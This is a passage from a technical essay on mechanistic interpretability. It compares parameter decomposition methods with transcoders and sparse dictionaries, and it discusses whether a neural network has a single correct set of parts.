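where r̂_t is the vector rebuilt from the feature strengths. The internal loss trains the active subcomponents to reproduce the matrix's output. The activation loss makes the gates double as a dictionary of features, and the sparsity loss keeps few of them active. In practice, Cao and colleagues replace the sparsity loss with a rule that keeps an average of 32 subcomponents active per token.

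The internal loss compares outputs at the matrix itself. The adversarial method instead learns which subcomponents matter from the model's final predictions, so its training signal must pass back through every later layer. Cao and colleagues suspect this is why the method does badly in deep models.

For most matrices, r_t comes from the residual stream before the matrix. For an attention layer's output matrix, it comes from the stream after the layer has written to it, so the gates depend partly on the result of the computation they are supposed to describe. The same concern applies to the adversarial method, whose importance network also takes later activations as input.

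### Transcoders as a special case

Suppose that r_t is simply x_t, that each gate uses the same direction as its subcomponent reads, and that λ_act is zero. A subcomponent is then active exactly when v_c · x_t is positive, and the formula becomes

ŷ_t = Σ_c ReLU(v_c · x_t) u_c

When the gate and its subcomponent read the same direction, ASPD is a transcoder without biases. Cao and colleagues conclude that a transcoder is a parameter decomposition method. ASPD is more general because the gate can have its own direction. Suppose a gate reads (1, 0), its subcomponent reads (0, 1), and the input is (2, −3). The gate is open, and the subcomponent contributes −3 times its write direction. A transcoder latent that reads (0, 1) would be inactive on this input because −3 is negative.

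Whether to accept the conclusion depends on what a parameter decomposition has to do. A 1 × 1 matrix whose only weight is 1 returns its input unchanged. A transcoder can do the same with two latents, one that reads 1 and writes 1 for positive inputs, and another that reads −1 and writes −1 for negative inputs. But as pieces of the weight, these latents are 1 × 1 and −1 × −1, which add up to 2 rather than 1. They also fail the ablation test, because leaving both pieces on for an input of 3 gives 6 instead of 3. Braun and colleagues would not count these pieces as a decomposition of the weight, even though the transcoder's outputs are exactly right. The correspondence also covers only a transcoder for one matrix, because the latents of a transcoder for a whole MLP layer have no single matrix to add up to.

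### Results on three matrices

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix in each of three models: the input matrix of the first MLP layer in GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B, and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. They trained every decomposition on two billion tokens. They used intruder detection, where guessing gives 0.20, and also measured the overlap between the sets of tokens that activate two different subcomponents. Low overlap means the subcomponents are not copies of one another.

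They also trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output, chose one of its latents as a target, and edited the matrix by subtracting the subcomponents that most affected that latent. The editing ratio in the table compares the share of the resulting change that fell on the target with the share when they removed random subcomponents, so a ratio of 1 is no better than chance. The last column shows results for the adversarial method with the internal loss added.

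| Measure and model | ASPD | Transcoder | Adversarial | Adversarial with internal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder score, GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Intruder score, Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Intruder score, Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Overlap, GPT-2 small | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Overlap, Gemma-2-2B | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Overlap, Qwen-3-8B | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
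| Editing ratio, GPT-2 small | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Editing ratio, Gemma-2-2B | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Editing ratio, Qwen-3-8B | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

On the two larger models, the adversarial method's subcomponents were nearly uninterpretable by this test. When Cao and colleagues edited for several target latents at once in Qwen, the ratio was 11.1 for ASPD and 0.8 for the adversarial method. They also asked a language model whether the texts that activate a subcomponent resemble those that activate the output latent it affects most. ASPD and the transcoder did about equally well, and better than random pairings, on all three models, while the adversarial method did much worse than either.

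The editing ratios make the edits look better than they were. In Qwen, only 5.3% of the total change from ASPD's single-target edits fell on the target, compared with 5.0% for the transcoder and 2.0% for the adversarial method. ASPD's ratio is therefore much higher than the transcoder's mostly because its random edits were worse. Subtracting a subcomponent also may not remove something that was there, since ASPD doesn't require the subcomponents to add up to W. In the single-weight example, subtracting either piece leaves 0, which disables the response to both positive and negative inputs.

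Cao and colleagues ran the adversarial method on single matrices, whereas its developers had decomposed all the attention and MLP matrices of their model together. They used the same loss weights on all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues warn that several settings usually need adjusting for each new model. Ignoring importance values below 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues did in their own intruder test, raised the score on GPT-2 from 0.37 to 0.53. That is about the same as the transcoder's score, which agrees with what Bushnaq and colleagues found on their small model. On Gemma and Qwen, the score rose only to 0.22 and 0.26. Cao and colleagues also tried a rule that adjusted the sparsity loss during training, but it didn't help.

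The results are good evidence that nobody can yet apply the adversarial method as published to one matrix of a large model and expect to understand the output. They don't show that the method's developers would have failed with the same matrices.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues had worked out in 2022 which attention heads are responsible. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and another group copies the remaining name. Cao and colleagues looked inside these heads by decomposing all 72 attention and MLP matrices of the model into 442,368 subcomponents. They ranked possible connections between subcomponents by

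Interact(c₁, c₂) = E[ g_c₂ g_c₁ (v_c₁ · x) ] (u_c₁ · v_c₂)

The first factor measures how strongly c₁ is active when c₂ is also active, which is similar to the correction Ameisen and colleagues used against interference. The second measures how well the output of c₁ matches what c₂ reads, like a virtual weight.

In a layer-3 head that detects duplicates, Cao and colleagues found a subcomponent that responds to repeated names and tokens. In a layer-5 induction head, a query subcomponent responds to names and a key subcomponent responds to tokens that follow names. Removing these two from the weights eliminated the head's attention from the second "John" to the word after the first "John". The outputs of both heads feed subcomponents in a layer-8 head that respond to names, and more strongly to repeated ones. Removing one query-key pair there greatly weakened the final token's attention to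 the second "John". They judged these edits by the change in attention, which is weaker evidence than a change in the model's answer would be.

The explanation is least satisfying at the last step, where a layer-9 head copies the name. The most important subcomponent active on "Mary" in that head responds to words for women. It strengthens one subcomponent that predicts female names and suppresses another that predicts male ones. Cao and colleagues found no subcomponent specific to Mary, and one for women's names could not distinguish Mary from another woman. The induction head also had a subcomponent for tokens after a name but none specific to tokens after "John". Cao and colleagues studied one sentence and took the list of heads from earlier work, so they refined a known circuit rather than discovering one. Still, their account explains how weights produce a behaviour in more detail than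 a list of heads does.

### The likely objection from the weight-based side

Bushnaq, Sharkey and their collaborators turned to weights partly to avoid assumptions about how networks represent information. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) argue that dictionary methods have trouble with features that don't lie along a single direction, such as those that form a curved surface in activation space. They add that this may be worse in networks without a clear stream that layers read from and write to, such as recurrent ones. ASPD brings these assumptions back, because each subcomponent's gate is an entry in a sparse dictionary. A mechanism that handles a multidimensional feature would have to be divided between several gates. Feature splitting may also return. Cao and colleagues found many subcomponents for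 tokens that follow a name, but only a few of those subcomponents mattered, and they name splitting as a possible cause.

ASPD also drops the two requirements that were supposed to separate a real decomposition from a lookup table. The parts must add up to the weights, and the network must still work when any combination of unneeded parts is removed. Cao and colleagues left these requirements out after testing them on the transcoder. Adding the faithfulness loss lowered the transcoder's intruder score from 0.54 to 0.45 on GPT-2 and from 0.60 to 0.36 on Qwen. Adding random ablations instead lowered the scores to 0.18 and 0.22, about the level of guessing. For the adversarial method with the internal loss, removing the ablation losses lowered the score on GPT-2 and raised it slightly on the other two models.

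This result may mean that the ablation requirement is a bad one, or that the transcoder's readable latents depended on solutions the requirement rules out, like the one for the single weight. Cao and colleagues think the requirement encourages parts that can be edited independently and prevents feature splitting by design, but they doubt that such parts are obtainable. The objection seems right that ASPD's subcomponents describe what a matrix does to typical activations and may not be pieces of the matrix at all. But the researchers who insist on the stricter standard have not yet met it in a large model.

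### Directions that change the output

Chrisman and colleagues had themselves dropped the requirement that parts add up to the weights. Their local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), published three months after APD, splits gradients instead. Its parts, which they call subnetworks, are low-rank directions in weight space. A small change to the weights along one of these directions would alter the output on some inputs and hardly affect it on others.

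For each input, the method picks another input at random and measures the difference D between the network's outputs on the two. It then computes ∇D, the gradient of that difference with respect to the weights, holding the second output fixed. Training looks for two matrices such that

∇D ≈ V_out Λ V_in ∇D

V_in converts the gradient into one number per subnetwork, Λ keeps only the largest 10% of these numbers in a batch, and V_out converts the remaining numbers back into a gradient. The columns of V_out are the subnetworks.

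In a network that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient on the input (1, 0) always points along w₁, and on (0, 1) it points along w₂. L3D therefore finds the same two parts whether the weights are (1, 1) or (5, 2). It finds the weight directions to which a network is sensitive on a given input, which are related to what the weights contain but not the same. It also cannot distinguish a direction from its opposite.

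On a toy model of superposition with five features in two dimensions, L3D found one subnetwork per feature, with a reconstruction error of 19%. Chrisman and colleagues then trained a network to output mixtures of ten inputs, so that the mechanisms had to share weights. The error was only 6.4%, and the mixing coefficients they derived from the subnetworks correlated closely with the true ones (r² = 0.92). When inputs always occurred in groups of five, the method found one subnetwork per group. In a network with four hidden layers that squares each of its five inputs, it found one subnetwork per input, but the error was 32%. Moving the weights some distance along one subnetwork's direction mainly changed the matching output.

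Chrisman and colleagues also tried their method on one attention layer of an eight-million-weight model trained on children's stories. One subnetwork had the most effect after "Once upon" and another after "Thank", where it affected the prediction of "you". These were among their favourite examples, but they say that most of the hundred subnetworks seemed interpretable. The error was 40%, so the subnetworks left out a lot. They did little tuning and describe the results as preliminary. More fundamentally, a gradient describes only small changes, and they don't know whether it is a reliable guide for every circuit.

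### Parts with few connections

APD and its successors look for parts that each input uses sparingly. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, instead look for parts with few connections. They approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two matrices A and B that consist largely of zeros. Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, is a rank-one path that reads from a limited number of input coordinates and writes to a limited number of output coordinates. Given activations h, written as rows, the method minimises

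E‖hW − hAB‖² subject to ‖A‖₀ + ‖B‖₀ ≤ K

where ‖A‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in A, and K is the total allowed. A solver borrowed from model compression improves A and B in turn. There is no gate, so every path operates on every input, and Yan and colleagues don't assume that a path has a single meaning.

On an MLP output matrix in GPT-2 small, the method needed only a few thousand tokens for a close approximation, while the trained alternatives needed about a million. It can also work from the weights alone, by minimising ‖W − AB‖². With K set to a quarter of the original number of weights, the weights-only version was closer to W than the version that uses data (a relative error of 0.366 rather than 0.415), but it changed the model's predictions more. Approximating the weights more closely therefore does not always preserve the model's behaviour better.

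To find a circuit, Yan and colleagues rank the paths by their estimated effect on a task, keep the highest-ranked ones and set the others to their average activation. On four tasks, their method preserved the same amount of the behaviour with fewer connections than a transcoder or a modified adversarial method. They found the same pattern in larger models, up to Qwen3.5-27B. But counting connections favours a method that makes them sparse, because an ordinary rank-one piece of that GPT-2 matrix has 3,840 connections, however simple its role. They also report needing fewer paths, which is more informative. They left the original adversarial method out of the circuit tests because its approximation of the single matrix never became good enough, so two separate groups have now had trouble using it this way.

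The sparse paths also depend on the coordinates of the residual stream. The stream can be rotated without changing what a model does, but this would make most of the zeros in a sparse write direction nonzero and so change the choice of parts.

When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP weight matrices of GPT-2 small, the errors accumulated and the loss was 3.90. Retraining the nonzero entries reduced it to 3.44. However, they retrained the entries to predict text rather than to match GPT-2, so the resulting paths may no longer describe how GPT-2 works. Of the six high-ranking paths they inspected in a number-comparison circuit, four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, and two to syntax or named entities. They also found that paths into an MLP layer often interact at the nonlinearity, and warned against treating each one as independent.

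### Models trained with sparse weights

Researchers can also train a network so that its weights are easier to read. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses "75% weight-sparse" to describe a model in which training holds 75% of the weights at zero. The aim is to get smaller circuits that researchers can inspect. According to Yan and colleagues, weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than dense models of similar ability.

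In these models, a single weight may be a sensible part. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this by asking when each weight matters. They set one weight to zero, found the positions in a text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to a hundred short computer programs that might pick out those positions. A program might select the words "import" and "from", for instance. To score a program f, they kept the weight only where f applied, and then only where it did not:

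recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / (CE_∅ − CE₀)

inverse = 1 − (CE_¬f − CE₀) / (CE_∅ − CE₀)

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

CE₀ is the model's normal loss, CE_∅ is the loss without the weight, and CE_f and CE_¬f are the losses with the weight kept only at the positions f selects or only at the other positions. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If keeping it only where f applies reduces the rise to 0.00004, the recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only elsewhere leaves a rise of 0.00036, the inverse is 0.1, and the score is 0.9. A weight passed if its best program scored at least 0.75 and applied to at most half of all positions.

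The abstract gives the share of weights with a short description of this kind as 12 to 31%, which doesn't match the rates in the results. On one new text, 35.3% of the sampled nonzero weights passed in a model trained on Python code and 17.2% in one trained on simple stories. Under a stricter test with ten new texts, the rates were 15.0% and 9.6%. The stricter figures are safer to rely on. They also show the clearest contrast with dense models, since the rates were only 1.5% for a dense version of the stories model and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Changing the language model that wrote the programs shifted the rates by up to 30 percentage points but didn't change the ranking of the four models.

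Individual weights can show distinctions that a neuron's activation does not show. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights matter for different kinds of numbers, such as those with one, two or three digits. In the stories model, a neuron that seems to detect verbs of speech has some weights that raise its activation on words like "whispered" and others that lower it on "thought" and "believed".

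Such a description states when a weight matters, but not what it does. The programs also use only nearby tokens, so they miss weights whose role depends on meaning or on a longer stretch of text. The results on dense models suggest that individual weights are poor units for dividing the networks people actually use. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply their test to frontier models once someone has found a better way to divide dense weights.

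## The view that a network has no single correct set of parts

Researchers now divide networks by several standards. They use sparse dictionaries to look for a few directions that rebuild the activations, adversarial parameter decomposition to look for a few pieces of weight that the output depends on, and sparse weight decomposition to look for pieces with few connections. Some researchers and philosophers doubt that any of these methods will find the correct division, because they doubt that one exists.

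### The argument from rival decompositions

The argument starts from two decompositions of the same network that each succeed by their own standard. They divide the network differently, and neither is a restatement of the other. Researchers have not agreed on which one is right or how both could be, so they do not yet know what a network's basic units are.

The four-layer language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed is probably this view's best real example. Its weight subcomponents and its transcoder latents did about equally well in the intruder test, and both reproduce much of the model's behaviour with few active parts. But calling either a success is generous, because the important subcomponents alone predict text noticeably worse than the full model, and transcoders also leave errors. A defender of either method could reply that the rivalry will end once one of them works properly.

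It is also hard to show that two decompositions really differ. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines when two models share an interpretation and gives an algorithm that tests for this without interpreting either model. This helps, but the algorithm compares two networks, and supporting the argument requires comparing two decompositions of the same network.

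The claim that no agreed account exists is much easier to support. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) surveyed interpretability research according to the units it uses, which they call mediators, meaning variables through which the input affects the output. They found that researchers often discuss mechanisms without defining the basic causal units, and argued that the best mediator depends on a study's goals. They also called for standard tests to compare kinds of mediator. Parameter decomposition appeared five months later and added another candidate.

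*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) describes the question of how to decompose a network as a core open problem, citing *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025). Bushnaq and Heimersheim, who work on weights, co-wrote that review with Lindsey and Batson, who work on features at Anthropic, so people on both sides have treated the matter as unsettled. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) compares the field with neuroscience and finds recurring difficulties in inferring mechanisms from observations. It proposes five principles for doing so more rigorously, which suggests that researchers do not yet agree on the standards.

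### Whether there is a fact to find

A network can have a correct set of parts even when researchers disagree about what they are. In their toy models of superposition, Elhage and colleagues chose the features themselves, so a different list would be wrong even if other researchers accepted it.

In a second toy case, no single set of parts is correct. Suppose a network consists only of a two-by-two matrix that leaves every input unchanged, and its inputs point equally often in every direction. One can split the matrix along any pair of perpendicular directions. Nothing about the matrix or its inputs favours one pair over another, so more research would not identify a correct pair. A language model might resemble the first case, the second, or each in different places.

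Williams and colleagues think the field has assumed, without examination, that each network has one correct decomposition, which they call the One True Decomposition. As an example of this belief, they quote the phrase "carving neural networks at their joints" from Sharkey and colleagues. They think the belief also affects how researchers interpret their results. For example, researchers usually treat the splitting of latents in larger dictionaries as a defect because they assume that only one number of latents is correct. Williams and colleagues would instead judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. They show that the assumption of a single correct decomposition is open to question, but not that it is false.

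A researcher can also decline to take a side, and use latents to predict and control a model without claiming that they are the model's real concepts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes this attitude, which philosophers call constructive empiricism. The paper treats underdetermination, in which several incompatible explanations fit all the evidence, as a normal part of reasoning from finite data. Researchers cannot choose between such explanations with more data alone, so they need further assumptions.

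### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested how many explanations the field's standards allow. They borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. They fixed both the behaviour to explain and the way of simplifying it, to avoid counting explanations that merely serve different purposes. Two explanations counted as incompatible if they described different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

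Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could test every possible circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output.

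The researchers tested each candidate circuit by deleting everything outside it, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. The same neuron can sometimes be read as different gates. For example, if a and b are each 0 or 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b) outputs 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if only 0 counts as false, and an AND gate if only 2 counts as true. The gates in one layer must be consistent with those in the next, which rules out some readings. Even so, the circuits averaged 535.8 valid readings each, or 45,543 in total.

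Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that hold its intermediate values. They tested candidate neurons with interchange interventions, in which researchers run the network on one input but give some neurons the activations they would have on another. If those neurons hold the value of "a or b", the network's output should change just as the algorithm's output does when that value changes. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the two outputs agree. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms but found 159 ways of placing them in the network that scored 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

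The ambiguity grew with network size. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers counted only the sparser circuits. The median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits. The whole network therefore has at least that many if its earlier layers contain any.

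Networks that had learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline stopped being significant after four gates. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so they may also have fewer explanations, but an effect that levels off at four gates is weak evidence for this. Méloux and colleagues accept that their findings may not apply to large models, but reply that anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear should show why.

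These counts include both different algorithms and the same algorithm found in different places, which is less troubling. The units were also whole neurons, not latents or pieces of weight. The experiment is still good evidence that more than one explanation can pass the usual tests perfectly.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Networks often spread information over many neurons, so an intermediate value may not belong to particular neurons. Researchers therefore usually apply an alignment map, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, and make the interchange in those coordinates. Most use a linear map, such as a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function.

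They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs it, under five assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as the set of all texts is. Every layer must keep enough information to tell all inputs apart and, for each possible output, must have some state that leads to it. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must solve the task. Roughly speaking, a complicated enough map can recognise the exact input from the activations, compute the algorithm's intermediate value and give that value its own coordinates. The map therefore performs a computation that is attributed to the network in the explanation.

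Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. One experiment used indirect object identification, the task that Cao and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small, with an algorithm whose only intermediate value was whether the giver was the first or second person named. With a nonlinear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% on language models with random weights. These models cannot do the task, so the theorem does not cover them.

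But the maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, which suggests that they had largely memorised the names. Testing on new names therefore gives researchers a practical way to reject such explanations. Linear maps also gave more sensible results. On a model with 410 million weights, their accuracy approached 100% only at the end of training and roughly followed the model's own success at the task. Sutter and colleagues see this as an intuitive reason to favour linear maps, but say they cannot justify it formally.

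The theorem shows that an intervention test means little unless researchers restrict the descriptions they consider. That restriction has to come from an assumption about how networks represent information, not from the test itself. The theorem does not make latents or weight components arbitrary, because both consist of linear directions.

### Choosing units by task

If researchers cannot identify a single correct set of parts from the evidence, they can choose parts that suit their task. Neel Nanda, whose mechanistic interpretability team works at Google DeepMind, is a prominent supporter of this kind of pragmatism. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It now works on problems it considers important for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence, and measures its progress on proxy tasks that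 stand in for those problems. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only when these fail.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet can tell that someone is testing it, in which steering (adding a vector to the model's activations) worked better than more complex methods. Nanda's argument is about research strategy, but the same reasoning extends to basic units. Researchers might use a single direction to change one behaviour and weight components to edit the weights, without needing to say which are the network's real parts.

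This kind of pragmatism does not imply that a network has no single correct set of parts, since one could exist but be too difficult to find. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead" and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

Méloux and colleagues describe an earlier dispute over the same issue. Critics of a popular method for finding alignment maps objected that its interventions could activate pathways the network does not normally use, and so misrepresent how the network works. Its defenders replied, among other things, that its explanations still let people predict and control the network. Both sides could be right about the method, because they wanted different things from an explanation.

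One objection to pragmatism is that nobody can foresee which knowledge will be useful. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them. A more specific objection is that parts which work on today's task may fail on new inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues give this as a reason to care about the network's own weights, because explaining a model in terms of other functions makes it hard to predict how the model will behave on unfamiliar data. A pragmatist can answer that such predictions are just another task on which to compare methods. That seems right, but the task is demanding, and a method that did well on it would look much like one that had found the real mechanisms.

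### What stricter criteria would rule out

Those who believe in a correct set of parts can also reply that the usual tests are too weak. When Méloux and colleagues tested a circuit, they deleted everything else at once. Bushnaq and colleagues reject tests of this kind, and a small example shows how much difference their stricter rule can make. Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, which are each 0 or 1, and four neurons:

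n₁ = ReLU(a − b)

n₂ = ReLU(b − a)

n₃ = ReLU(a + b)

n₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The network computes XOR with the output n₁ + n₂ + n₃ − 2n₄, where any positive number counts as true. Neurons n₁ and n₂ alone also compute XOR, as "a without b, or b without a", and so do n₃ and n₄ alone, as "a or b, but not both". Both explanations use two neurons, and they are equally good if the test is to delete the remaining neurons.

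A stricter rule requires the answer to stay correct when any combination of neurons outside the circuit is partly or wholly removed. The circuit of n₃ and n₄ meets this rule. The circuit of n₁ and n₂ does not, because if both inputs are 1, removing n₄ and leaving n₃ gives an output of 2, which counts as true when the answer should be false. But n₁, n₂ and n₄ together do meet the rule, so the explanation "a without b, or b without a" survives with one extra neuron. Méloux and colleagues doubt that a difference of one neuron is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

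They suggest a similar remedy, which is to require a causal justification for every component an explanation leaves out. This would probably reduce their counts a great deal, but the example shows that it might not reduce them to one.

It is also unclear how strict the rule should be. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, and suggest asking which ablations people will realistically want to perform, and on what data. The standard for a network's true mechanisms would then depend partly on what researchers plan to do with them, which brings back some of the pragmatism the standard was supposed to avoid.

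The lack of a single correct set of parts may matter less if the possible sets differ only in how finely they divide the network. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a future version of their method could offer a range of descriptions, from a short one with only the most important subcomponents to a long one that recovers the model's full performance. If each shorter description were contained in the longer ones, they would not be rivals.

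### Coordinates, levels and questions

Some apparent disagreements are only changes of coordinates. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines such a change, called a translation, as a one-to-one correspondence between the possible values of two sets of variables. For example, one can describe a system by two numbers x and y, or by their sum s and difference d. Raising s by 2 while holding d fixed is the same intervention as raising x and y by 1 each. Both descriptions lead to the same predictions about the effects of any change, so it makes little sense to ask which pair contains the real parts.

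Because even an exact translation can make a simple intervention look complicated, Geiger and colleagues say that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a set of permitted translations. Sometimes a modest set is enough, as in a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Researchers could not find the expected algorithm in groups of neurons, but they found it after rotating a hidden layer. Geiger and colleagues think the choice of permitted translations should depend on what we want from a computational explanation.

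This reply does not settle the dispute between features and weight components. Bushnaq and colleagues call their components "just a different set of coordinates" for the original weights, since any combination of them gives weights that the same architecture could have. A transcoder is not a change of coordinates in this sense, because it replaces a layer with a much wider one, often with a different nonlinearity. The new layer can compute things that the original could not, so there is no exact translation between the two.

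Other disagreements may arise from describing a network at different levels. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of them is the real mechanism. There are facts about each level, and the parts at one level contain the parts at the next. A broad latent might similarly contain the narrower ones that replace it in a larger dictionary. But a transcoder latent and a rank-one piece of a weight matrix are roughly the same size, and neither contains the other.

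Accounts of features and accounts of mechanisms may also answer different questions. Williams and colleagues distinguish the content of a representation (what it is about) from its vehicle (the internal state that carries the content). Researchers use "feature" for both. Whether a model represents sentiment is a question about content, while which direction in its activations does so is a question about vehicles. Parameter decomposition is meant to answer a further question, namely which weights produce and use that direction. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly point out that dictionary methods are designed to find a short description of the activations, while their own method is designed to find a short description of the weights in use.

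This is the most convincing attempt to reconcile the two views, but it leaves some conflicts. Braun and colleagues' definition of a feature, for instance, excludes any latent that no mechanism responds to. The two approaches can also lead to different predictions about the effect of removing part of the network, in which case at least one prediction is wrong.

### The age of the methods

Disagreement between the two approaches is weak evidence that a network has no single correct set of parts, because both are new and neither has fully met its own standard on a large model. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that theorists could help by formalising the core assumptions of interpretability and by explaining how mechanisms form during training. Such an explanation might give a reason, independent of any decomposition method, to favour one set of parts.

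The fact that the methods are new is not evidence that a network has a single correct set of parts. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms equally on every input, because otherwise nobody could divide it into separate parts. They regard components that meet all their requirements as strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but concede that this requires people to "accept philosophically that such mechanisms can be said to exist" outside toy networks. They do not argue for accepting this, so the case for it depends on how the components behave, including whether training finds the same ones each time.

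## Where the two descriptions of one network differ

A list of features and a list of weight components for the same network can differ in three ways. They may differ only by a change of coordinates, as when we describe two numbers by their sum and difference. They may differ in grain, so that each part on one list is a sum of parts on the other. Or they may conflict by leading to different predictions about how the original network will behave after the same alteration.

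These possibilities need different tests. To check for a change of coordinates, one can translate an ablation from one description into the other and see whether the outputs match. To check for a difference of grain, one can remove a large part, then remove all the smaller parts that are supposed to make it up, and compare the effects. To expose a conflict, one has to find an alteration whose effects the two descriptions predict differently, then make that alteration in the original network, because a test on a transcoder would only show how the transcoder behaves.

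### Agreement in the toy model of superposition

In the toy model with three colours and two hidden dimensions, the features are the directions for red, green and blue. The weight components are the columns of W. Each reads one input and writes one colour's direction, so the write directions are the feature directions. In the next matrix, Wᵀ, the same component reads its colour's direction and writes to one output. Braun and colleagues point out that these components imply more directions than the hidden layer has dimensions, even though their method never searches for directions in the activations.

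The two descriptions also lead to the same predictions. If red and green both have the value 0.8, the hidden vector is (0.4, 0.69). Subtracting the red feature leaves (−0.4, 0.69), and the network outputs 0.8 for green and zero for the other two. Deleting the red column from the weights gives the same hidden vector and the same output. The two descriptions are related by a change of coordinates, and no experiment on the network could favour one over the other.

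The two approaches still deal with interference differently. If only green is present, the dot product with the red direction is negative, and a latent for red stays inactive because its own ReLU removes the negative value. The red component in Wᵀ has no such threshold, so it responds to the interference, but parameter decomposition counts it as inactive because the response doesn't change the output. The two rules give the same result in this network, but in larger ones a part can respond strongly without affecting the output.

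### A layer that applies a linear map

Braun and colleagues illustrate the difference with a thought experiment in which a hidden layer only applies a linear map in d dimensions to data from a language model. A transcoder can describe this layer with more and more latents, each for a narrower range of inputs. Parameter decomposition should instead return a single d-dimensional component, however many components it is allowed.

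The simplest case is a two-dimensional layer that leaves its input unchanged and receives inputs from every direction. Suppose the transcoder can use only one latent at a time, and each latent reads and writes the same direction. With four latents spaced evenly around the circle, an input can be up to 45 degrees from the nearest one, and the error can reach 71% of the input's length. With 12 latents the largest error is 26%, and with 36 it is 9%. Adding latents always makes the transcoder more accurate, even though describing the layer doesn't take 36 parts.

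Weight components can't divide the layer this way because they have to add up to its weights. Twelve rank-one pieces along the same directions as the 12 latents add up to six times the original matrix. Dividing each piece by six corrects the sum, but each piece then gives only a sixth of the right output for an input along its own direction. The network needs nearly all the pieces on every input, so the finer division no longer makes the description sparser.

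The sum alone does not rule out the narrow pieces. All 12 can stay at full strength if a leftover component equal to minus five times the matrix is added to correct the total. This is the same trick as in the lookup table, and the ablation rule excludes it because removing the leftover while keeping the narrow pieces makes the output six times too large. Bushnaq and colleagues make the same argument about a mechanism split into many narrow pieces, where leaving in the supposedly unimportant ones makes the output too large and turns it in the wrong direction. The result depends on both faithfulness and the ablation rule, though Braun and colleagues attribute it to faithfulness.

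Methods that use only rank-one pieces cannot directly return a d-dimensional component. They return d pieces, and someone then has to recognise that the pieces belong together. In the toy model, for example, the stochastic method used two pieces for the identity matrix. The grouping can be hard to see from the pieces themselves. In the compressed computation network, the 50 pieces that Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey read as one component looked noisy and did not line up with any particular inputs.

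The adversarial method's clustering formula would support that reading, because merging pieces that are always important together shortens the description for any α. Without this merging, a rank-one method would split a layer that has one part into d parts.

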